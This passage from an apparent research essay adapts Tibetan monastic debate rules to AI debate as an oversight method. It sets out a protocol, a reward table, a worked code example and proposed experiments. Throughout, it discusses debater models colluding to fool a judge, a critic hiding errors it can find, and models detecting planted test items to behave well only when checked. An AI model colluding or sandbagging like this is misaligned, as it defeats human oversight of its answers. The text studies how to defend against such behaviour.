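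The deal therefore depends on the models having a goal besides the reward. The DeepMind team warns that if developers use debate to supervise models that are already misaligned, the debaters "could easily collude" to fool the judge. UK AISI adds that the judge might collude too. Its plan uses an AI model to imitate human judges, and that model could misrepresent their views to help the debaters. Even a judge that always reaches the right verdict would not prevent every problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a correct verdict does not control what else a transcript conveys.

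### Partners and bystanders in the monastery

Monks who swap roles practise both attack and defence. Swapping also gives AI debaters an opportunity to trade favours, since the one attacking now will soon have to defend and would benefit from a lenient opponent. When one model plays both roles, it is on both sides of any such trade. Developers could make deals between separate models harder by changing opponents often, so that a debater that ignores an opponent's error cannot expect that opponent to return the favour.

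Several features of monasteries make such deals unlikely to last. Classmates learn from different teachers, so they are less likely than two copies of a model to share every mistake. The closest equivalent for AI debate would be to use models from different developers, though these still tend to make many of the same errors.

Monks also debate where others can hear them. When a debate between two monks goes well, those who have finished their own gather round, sometimes a hundred or more, and some join in on one side or the other. In a formal debate, the audience can take over the questioning if the challenger gets stuck. Dreyfus does not describe this as a protection against collusion, but it would work as one, because a challenger who went easy on a friend would risk someone else asking the awkward question.

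An outside challenger could do the same in an AI debate. After Bob has written his critique, another model would read the exchange and could raise a mistake he had passed over. If the judge agreed, the outsider would collect the votes Bob had given up. Suppose the outsider catches one hidden mistake in five. In the two-day example, a model that keeps the deal would then expect to earn 0.85 instead of 1, because one time in five its false answer would get only two votes. Honest criticism would be the better choice even though the outsider misses most mistakes.

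With such an outsider, a weak judge could also apply the Indian rule that penalises a challenger for missing a fault, because she would only have to decide whether the outsider's objection was sound.

DeepMind's results are a reason to keep the trained critic when adding an outsider. Alice could also learn the weaknesses of an outsider that never changed, so developers would need to rotate or update it. The outsider would need the same limits as Bob, since it could also win votes with false accusations. If it shared Bob's weights, it might share his blind spots or collude with him and Alice.

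### Examinations that nobody could fail

Public questioning may not be a real test if everyone present wants the same result. Before 1959, a student who had finished the Collected Topics defended a thesis before the monks of his regional house, his group within the monastery. He could not fail; if he did badly, more experienced scholars answered for him. Dreyfus suggests that the purpose was to mark his passage to the next stage of study, not to find out what he knew. In some later examinations, one class debated another, and many students said very little throughout.

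This shows that a debate can keep its roles, questions and audience after it has stopped separating strong candidates from weak ones. It was not collusion in the sense that worries AI researchers, because nobody was deceiving anyone. An outsider who knew only that every candidate had passed could not tell how good any of them was. Similarly, an AI developer who sees a model win every debate cannot judge the model from those wins unless somebody has checked that weaker answers lose.

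The highest geshe degree had a stricter test. Candidates first went to the Dalai Lama's summer palace, where they took turns questioning each other on all five major texts in front of one of his assistants, and sometimes in front of the Dalai Lama himself. They could fail there, and the Thirteenth Dalai Lama sent a few back, which humiliated both the candidates and the abbots who had approved them. These examiners came from outside the monastery and had less reason to protect its reputation. Monasteries in exile have introduced yearly tests and written papers, which students sometimes fail.

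AI developers could similarly give some debates to examiners who had no part in the training. The developers could include answers that the examiners know to be false and count how often the critic exposes them. If the critic can find those mistakes when asked directly but doesn't point them out in debate, the developers have evidence that it is holding back. A capable model might recognise the planted answers and behave well only on those, so the planted answers would have to closely resemble ordinary ones.

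### The proper opponent

Monks rely on self-examination as well as on rules and audiences. According to Dreyfus, teachers often tell students to examine and correct their motives, because skill in debate can make people proud. Geluk textbooks also describe an ideal listener, the "proper opponent", whom Nemoto examines in *Who is a Proper Opponent?* (2013). A proper opponent seeks the truth rather than trying to refute his partner's views, and he is the person to whom his partner can most effectively teach the truth with a proof. Nemoto finds that Geluk authors use this figure to explain how one person's argument can give another knowledge, and that they are more interested in teaching than in competition.

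The proper opponent is thus very different from the challenger who shouts and claps in the courtyard. His nearest counterpart in an AI debate is the judge, who is supposed to follow a proof and learn from it. The debaters don't have to do this. AI debate is meant to reward them for exposing errors, so that they will do it whether or not they care about the truth.

DeepMind's experiment included a small test of whether instructions could give Bob the right motive. In one version, the instructions called him an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and told him to confirm that Alice was right whenever he found no serious mistake. In another, they told him to present the strongest evidence against her. By the end of training, Bob behaved the same way in both versions because his reward was the same. Instructions alone are unlikely to make a model a proper opponent if training rewards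 it for being something else.

A cooperative approach can still do well when the models are honest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using difficult questions that require expert knowledge. They asked two models that disagreed to find the main point on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when the models agreed or ran out of turns, and a weaker model then judged the result. The judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after a standard debate in which neither model could change its answer.

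Part of the cooperative method's advantage is that the judge has less to decide. If the models agree on the right answer, the judge only has to accept it. But if they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will probably accept that too, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The researchers assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say dishonest models would be a similar problem for both methods, but this seems too generous to the cooperative one, because two colluding models would only have to agree on a falsehood, and neither would lose any reward by doing so.

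A developer could combine cooperation and opposition by having the models identify their main point of disagreement together, then argue about it for opposed rewards. Monks do something similar when they agree on terms before the challenger attacks. Colluding models could still choose a harmless point to avoid the one that matters, so an outside challenger should be free to raise a different one.

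## An AI debate protocol written from the Tibetan rules

Most of what an engineer would need to run AI debates under Tibetan rules already exists. Since 1970, philosophers have had formal dialogue games that record each speaker's commitments. Medieval European universities taught a related game, and since 2023 AI researchers have made language models cross-examine one another. Nobody appears to have combined these with the three Tibetan replies. The protocol proposed here does, but it is untested.

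### Keeping a record

The philosopher Charles Hamblin described a record of commitments in his 1970 book *Fallacies*. Walton (2011) explains in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* that each speaker has a list of commitments, which changes as the dialogue goes on. A speaker is committed to whatever he states or agrees to, and to anything that clearly follows from these, whether or not he believes it. If asked "Why A?", he may repeat A, withdraw it, or give a reason B together with "if B, then A".

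A speaker who is committed to both A and not-A must give up one of them when the other speaker demands it. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, gives the example of someone who says he never answers questions and then agrees that this was his answer. Krabbe considers him to have lost, as Tibetan monks would, because he has to give up his thesis.

Krabbe's main concern is that Hamblin's speakers can keep withdrawing commitments forever. A challenger may build an argument on a premise that the speaker then withdraws. But a debater who never withdraws a commitment, even when faced with a good argument, is also unreasonable. Krabbe suggests attaching a small penalty to withdrawal. For example, a speaker who withdraws one reason could also lose the rest of the argument it belonged to.

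### A medieval game of consistency

In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, European students of logic learned a form of disputation called obligationes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes the best-known version. An opponent puts forward a statement, often one that both players know is false, and a respondent agrees to maintain it. The respondent must then concede, deny or doubt each further statement until the opponent says time is up. Under Walter Burley's rules, he concedes what follows from the original statement and his earlier answers, denies what conflicts with them, and answers everything else according to what he knows.

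Suppose the respondent has to maintain that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. If the opponent first says that Atlanta lies south of the Mason–Dixon Line, Pennsylvania's southern border, the respondent concedes this because it is true. He must then concede that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line. If the opponent instead starts by saying that the capital lies south of the line, the respondent denies it because the real capital is north of it. He must then deny that Atlanta lies south of the line. He knows the same facts in both games, but gives opposite answers because the opponent made the statements in a different order.

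Burley's rules guarantee that the respondent never has to contradict himself, even when his thesis is false, but the opponent can still make him say absurd things. Suppose the thesis is that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. The opponent proposes that either Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania or Pittsburgh is in France. The respondent concedes this because he knows the first half is true. But his thesis contradicts the first half, so he is now committed to Pittsburgh being in France.

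This trick works only if the respondent knows his thesis is false. An AI challenger could use it against a defender that lies about its thesis but tells the truth about everything else, but a defender that thinks ahead could refuse the first step.

Roger Swyneshed proposed simpler rules in the 1330s. His respondent considers only the thesis and can forget his other answers, so he may concede that you are in Rome or running, that you are not in Rome, and that you are not running. Any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three, so a judge who saw only two at a time would miss the contradiction.

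### Language models under cross-examination

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) used one language model to question another about a factual claim the second had made. In one case, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage was Hera, but the model answered Hymenaeus when asked who the god of marriage was. Across four sets of questions, the method caught over 70 per cent of false claims, and more than 80 per cent of the claims it rejected were false. When GPT-3 was used to question itself without follow-up questions, the share of false claims caught was about six or seven percentage points lower.

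These were early models, and the examiner could use its own knowledge to decide whether a claim was true. The results therefore do not show how well contradictions alone would work. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) is closer to the Tibetan method. It generates yes-or-no questions from a model's explanation, along with the answers consistent with that explanation. A checker then compares the model's replies with those answers.

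In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions to language models playing invented people and to 63 real people. One model gave a name for its spouse, 2004 as the year that spouse died, and 2018 as the year they married. As in Swyneshed's game, the contradiction appears only when all three answers are put together.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model can avoid contradictions by not addressing the question. For one group of models, 96 per cent of answers were free of contradictions, compared with 94 per cent of people's. But only 20 per cent of those models' answers addressed the question, compared with 86 per cent of people's.

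The existing system closest to the protocol proposed here is PERSUASIO. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports 192 debates about British politics that used it. The system records the debaters' commitments, limits which kinds of move can answer which, and declares a draw after 40 turns. People who compared extracts from the debates found all nine versions of the language models more persuasive than any of the thirteen human debaters. But when the debaters were ranked by formal wins, a person came first and the most persuasive model came thirteenth.

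That formal ranking is hard to interpret because a model lost only if it judged that it had conceded or withdrawn its original claim, so a model could do well by refusing to concede. PERSUASIO shows that language models can debate with a running record, but it also shows why someone other than the debaters should decide when one has lost.

In *Elenchus* (2026), a person defends a position while a language model records what the person accepts and denies, and points out apparent conflicts. The person can then accept or contest each conflict. In the protocol below, a judge makes that decision instead.

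### The rules

The roles, the fixed form of a consequence and the three replies come from Tibetan debate. The rest comes from the formal systems above or is a guess that an experiment could correct.

1. **Preparation.** The judge and both debaters agree on the question and on what its main terms mean. They also list premises that neither debater may deny later. A premise goes on the list only if both debaters accept it.
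2. **Thesis.** The defender states its root thesis and a reason.
3. **Consequence.** The challenger says, "It follows that S is P, because S is R." It may do this up to 20 times.
4. **Reply.** The defender says "I accept", "the reason is not established" or "there is no pervasion". If it rejects a premise, it adds "false" or "unproved". It may instead say "the question is faulty", but must then give two meanings and a reply under each.
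5. **Record.** Software lists the defender's commitments. "I accept" adds the conclusion, the reason and the pervasion. "False" adds the denial of the premise, and "unproved" adds nothing. A defender who answers "there is no pervasion" also accepts the reason.
6. **Charge.** The challenger may pick two statements from the record or the fixed premises and say that they conflict. The judge sees only those two and decides whether both could be true.
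7. **Withdrawal.** If the two conflict and one is the root thesis, the defender loses. Otherwise it must withdraw one that is not a fixed premise, along with anything that depended on it. The challenger then gets one extra consequence, up to a total of 30.

The reply "unproved" serves the same purpose as the medieval "I doubt it", which has no equivalent among the Tibetan replies. The challenger does not have to believe the premises it proposes, but it is responsible for any contradiction it alleges.

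Showing the judge only two statements keeps her task small, but the challenger has to do more work when a conflict involves three. In Swyneshed's example, the challenger would say, "It follows that you are running, because you are in Rome or running, and you are not in Rome." If the defender accepts, the record contains both "you are running" and "you are not running". This step uses one of the 20 consequences. A conflict spread over many statements might use up all of them.

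### What each ending is worth

As in DeepMind's training experiment, the two debaters' rewards add up to one.

| How the debate ends | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees that the defender contradicted its root thesis | 1 | 0 |
| The judge rejects the challenger's charge | 0 | 1 |
| The challenger abandons the attack | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The challenger runs out of consequences (stalemate) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

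The first reward encourages the defender to answer carefully, but a defender with a true thesis can still lose everything through one careless answer. A developer could give the challenger a smaller reward when the contradiction depends on a premise that nobody has checked. The second reward follows Sakya Pandita in punishing false charges, but a judge who misses a real contradiction will punish a good challenger.

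The challenger earns more for abandoning an attack (0.3) than for a stalemate (0.2), because otherwise it would do better to keep asking pointless questions. If finding a contradiction earns 1 and the challenger's chance of finding one is *p*, its expected reward for continuing is *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.8*p*. This is less than 0.3 when *p* is below one in eight, so the challenger should give up in that case.

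Rewarding the challenger for giving up could go wrong early in training. If it finds contradictions in fewer than one debate in eight, it may learn to abandon every attack and never improve. A developer could start with a reward of 0.2 for both endings and later raise the reward for giving up.

The reward for a stalemate is the hardest to set. Robinson and colleagues split draws equally, but an equal split would penalise a defender who survives 20 questions about a true thesis. Giving the defender 0.8 would let it earn that reward by answering "unproved" to everything. Kim and colleagues deal with evasion by combining the share of answers without contradictions with the share that address the question. If an AI debate did this, the challenger could gain by asking questions that nobody can answer.

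### A run that ends in a contradiction

Suppose a program calculates the average of a list of numbers. The defender claims that the program handles every input safely because it validates every input. During the preparation, the debaters and the judge agree on what three terms mean. An input is any list that a user can submit, including an empty one. Validating a list means checking its entries and rejecting the list if any entry is not a number. The program handles a list safely if it does not crash.

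They also take three fixed premises from the code:

- The program rejects a list only if one of its entries is not a number.
- It averages every list it does not reject, by dividing the total by the number of entries.
- Dividing by zero crashes it.

In the table, each move after the first is a consequence and its reply, with the words "it follows that" left out. The record after any move is all the numbered statements up to that row. The table also leaves out the pervasions of later moves, which follow from the agreed meanings and fixed premises.

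| Move | Challenger | Defender | Added to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the thesis | States the thesis and reason | 1. The program handles every input safely. 2. It validates every input. 3. It handles whatever it validates safely. |
| 2 | The program validates the empty list, because the empty list is an input | I accept | 4. The empty list is an input. 5. The program validates it. |
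| 3 | The program does not reject the empty list, because the list has no entries | I accept | 6. The empty list has no entries. 7. The program does not reject it. |
| 4 | The empty list makes the program divide by zero, because it has no entries and the program averages it | The reason is not established (unproved) | Nothing |
| 5 | The program averages the empty list, because it does not reject it | I accept | 8. The program averages the empty list. |
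| 6 | Repeats move 4 | I accept | 9. The empty list makes the program divide by zero. |
| 7 | The empty list crashes the program, because it makes the program divide by zero | I accept | 10. The empty list crashes the program. |
| 8 | The program does not handle every input safely, because the empty list crashes it | I accept | 11. The program does not handle every input safely. |

The challenger says that statements 1 and 11 conflict. The judge can see that they do without knowing anything about programming, so the defender loses. A different reply at move 8 would have conflicted with statement 10, statement 4 or the agreed meaning of "safely". Withdrawing an earlier answer would only have delayed the loss, because the fixed premises lead back to the same conclusion. Those premises come from the code, so the judge can also conclude that the thesis is false.

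However, anyone who had read the code closely enough to pick out those three premises beforehand was already close to finding the fault. The protocol would be more useful if software could extract thousands of such facts from a large program, leaving the challenger to find the three that matter.

### A defender that is consistently wrong

Perdue describes the Tibetan defender's goal as giving a consistent set of responses, but a defender can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose that, in the same debate, the defender refuses to put the first premise on the list. At move 3, it answers that there is no pervasion and that the premise is false, because the program rejects the empty list.

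The challenger says it follows that the code contains an instruction to reject empty lists, and the defender accepts. The challenger says it follows that a user who submits an empty list gets an error message instead of an average, and the defender accepts again. According to the record, the program rejects the empty list, has an instruction to do so, and shows the user an error message. All three statements are false, but they are consistent with each other and support the thesis. If the defender accepts 20 consequences this way, it earns 0.8 for defending a program that crashes.

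Cohen and colleagues saw something similar in a sample of 96 examinations. When the examiner accepted a false claim, the model under questioning had given wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. One model said that an octahedron has eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. Both of the model's answers are right for a cube, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed the mistake.

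*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) deals with the same problem in models that judge claims in several languages. A model can be consistent by giving the same wrong answer in two languages, so the study measures consistency only on claims that the model judges correctly in English. This requires knowing the right answers, and the judge in an AI debate doesn't know them.

The judge could give the program an empty list and see what happens. The rules should therefore let her add a premise she has checked herself, even if a debater objects. But many of the questions people want to use AI debate for can't be tested this way, and on those the protocol does not protect against a defender that lies consistently.

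### A word that changes meaning

The protocol can also rule against a defender that has told the truth. Suppose the thesis is only that the program validates every input, and nobody has defined "validates". A user submits the list "four, six". The program checks the list, finds no numerals and rejects it.

The challenger says it follows that the program validates this list, because the list is an input. The defender accepts, taking "validates" to mean "checks". The challenger then says it follows that the program does not validate this list, because it rejects it. The defender accepts again, now taking "validates" to mean "approves". The record contains these two statements:

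- The program validates the list "four, six".
- The program does not validate the list "four, six".

To the judge, this looks like a plain contradiction. If the challenger uses the second statement to draw the consequence that the program does not validate every input, a defender that still has not noticed the change in meaning will accept it and lose. The fixed wording made this mistake more likely, because in ordinary prose the defender might have written "checks" the first time and "approves" the second.

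The defender should have called the second question faulty. If "validate" means "check", the defender answers "there is no pervasion", because the program can check a list and still reject it. If it means "approve", the defender answers "I accept". A defender that notices the ambiguity only after the charge should have one chance to replace the word in both statements. The judge would then see that the two statements are consistent, because the program checks the list but does not approve it.

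A dishonest defender could use the same chance to explain away a real contradiction. Letting the debaters argue about whether the new wording is fair may not help. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that a debate about whether someone is arguing fairly may be harder to judge than the original question. A better check would be to have software put the new wording into every earlier statement that used the word, then let the challenger look for conflicts again.

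Contradictions can also be hard to notice when the wording changes. *RankJudge* (2026) tests AI judges by instructing a model to contradict itself subtly, for instance by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors". Seeing the two phrases side by side would make the change easier to notice, but the judge would still have to decide whether it is a contradiction, since the primary factor can also be one of several.

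### Testing one rule at a time

An engineer could start with 400 small programs, half of which contain a planted fault that makes them crash. The same models would debate every program under each version of the rules, with one rule changed at a time. Because the order of questions can change the answers, each program would need several debates.

| Rule and alternative | What to measure | Result that would count against the rule |
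|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies, or free text | Faulty programs exposed, and sound programs whose defender loses | Free text exposes at least as many faults without condemning more sound programs |
| Conflicting pair, or whole transcript | How often the judge is wrong about whether the defender contradicted itself | Judges who read the whole transcript make fewer mistakes |
| Challenger not liable for false premises, or liable | Sound programs whose defender loses after accepting a false premise | Liability reduces these losses and exposes as many faults |
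| Fixed premises, or none | Faulty programs whose defender survives to a stalemate or an abandoned attack | As many survive with fixed premises as without them |

The free-text debates would need a word limit, like the one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Without one, free text might lose only because of padding. A limit can also cut good objections short, so the engineer should test both a short limit and a generous one. If fixed replies beat free text only under the short limit, the limit may be the cause.

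For the second test, two groups of judges could look at the same finished debates, with real and apparent contradictions planted in them. The pair may help, since in experiments by Jiang and colleagues, reducing a disagreement to a simpler point raised weak judges' accuracy by up to 27.5 per cent in some conditions. But the two models in those experiments chose the point together, whereas here the challenger chooses the pair and may leave out something that matters.

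In the third test, a liable challenger could lose 0.1 for each premise it proposes that is false according to the answer key. It might then ask fewer questions, so the engineer must also count the faults it exposes. The fourth test needs an extra version in which one in ten of the fixed premises is wrong. If honest defenders then lose more often than the correct premises expose faults, the list does more harm than good.

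Small differences would be hard to detect. If one version exposed 50 per cent of 200 faulty programs and another exposed 60 per cent of a different 200, the margin of error on the difference would be almost ten percentage points. Using the same programs for both versions should reduce that margin. The engineer should also repeat any test with promising results after training the debaters on the rewards, since an untrained defender may not try answering "unproved" 20 times in a row.
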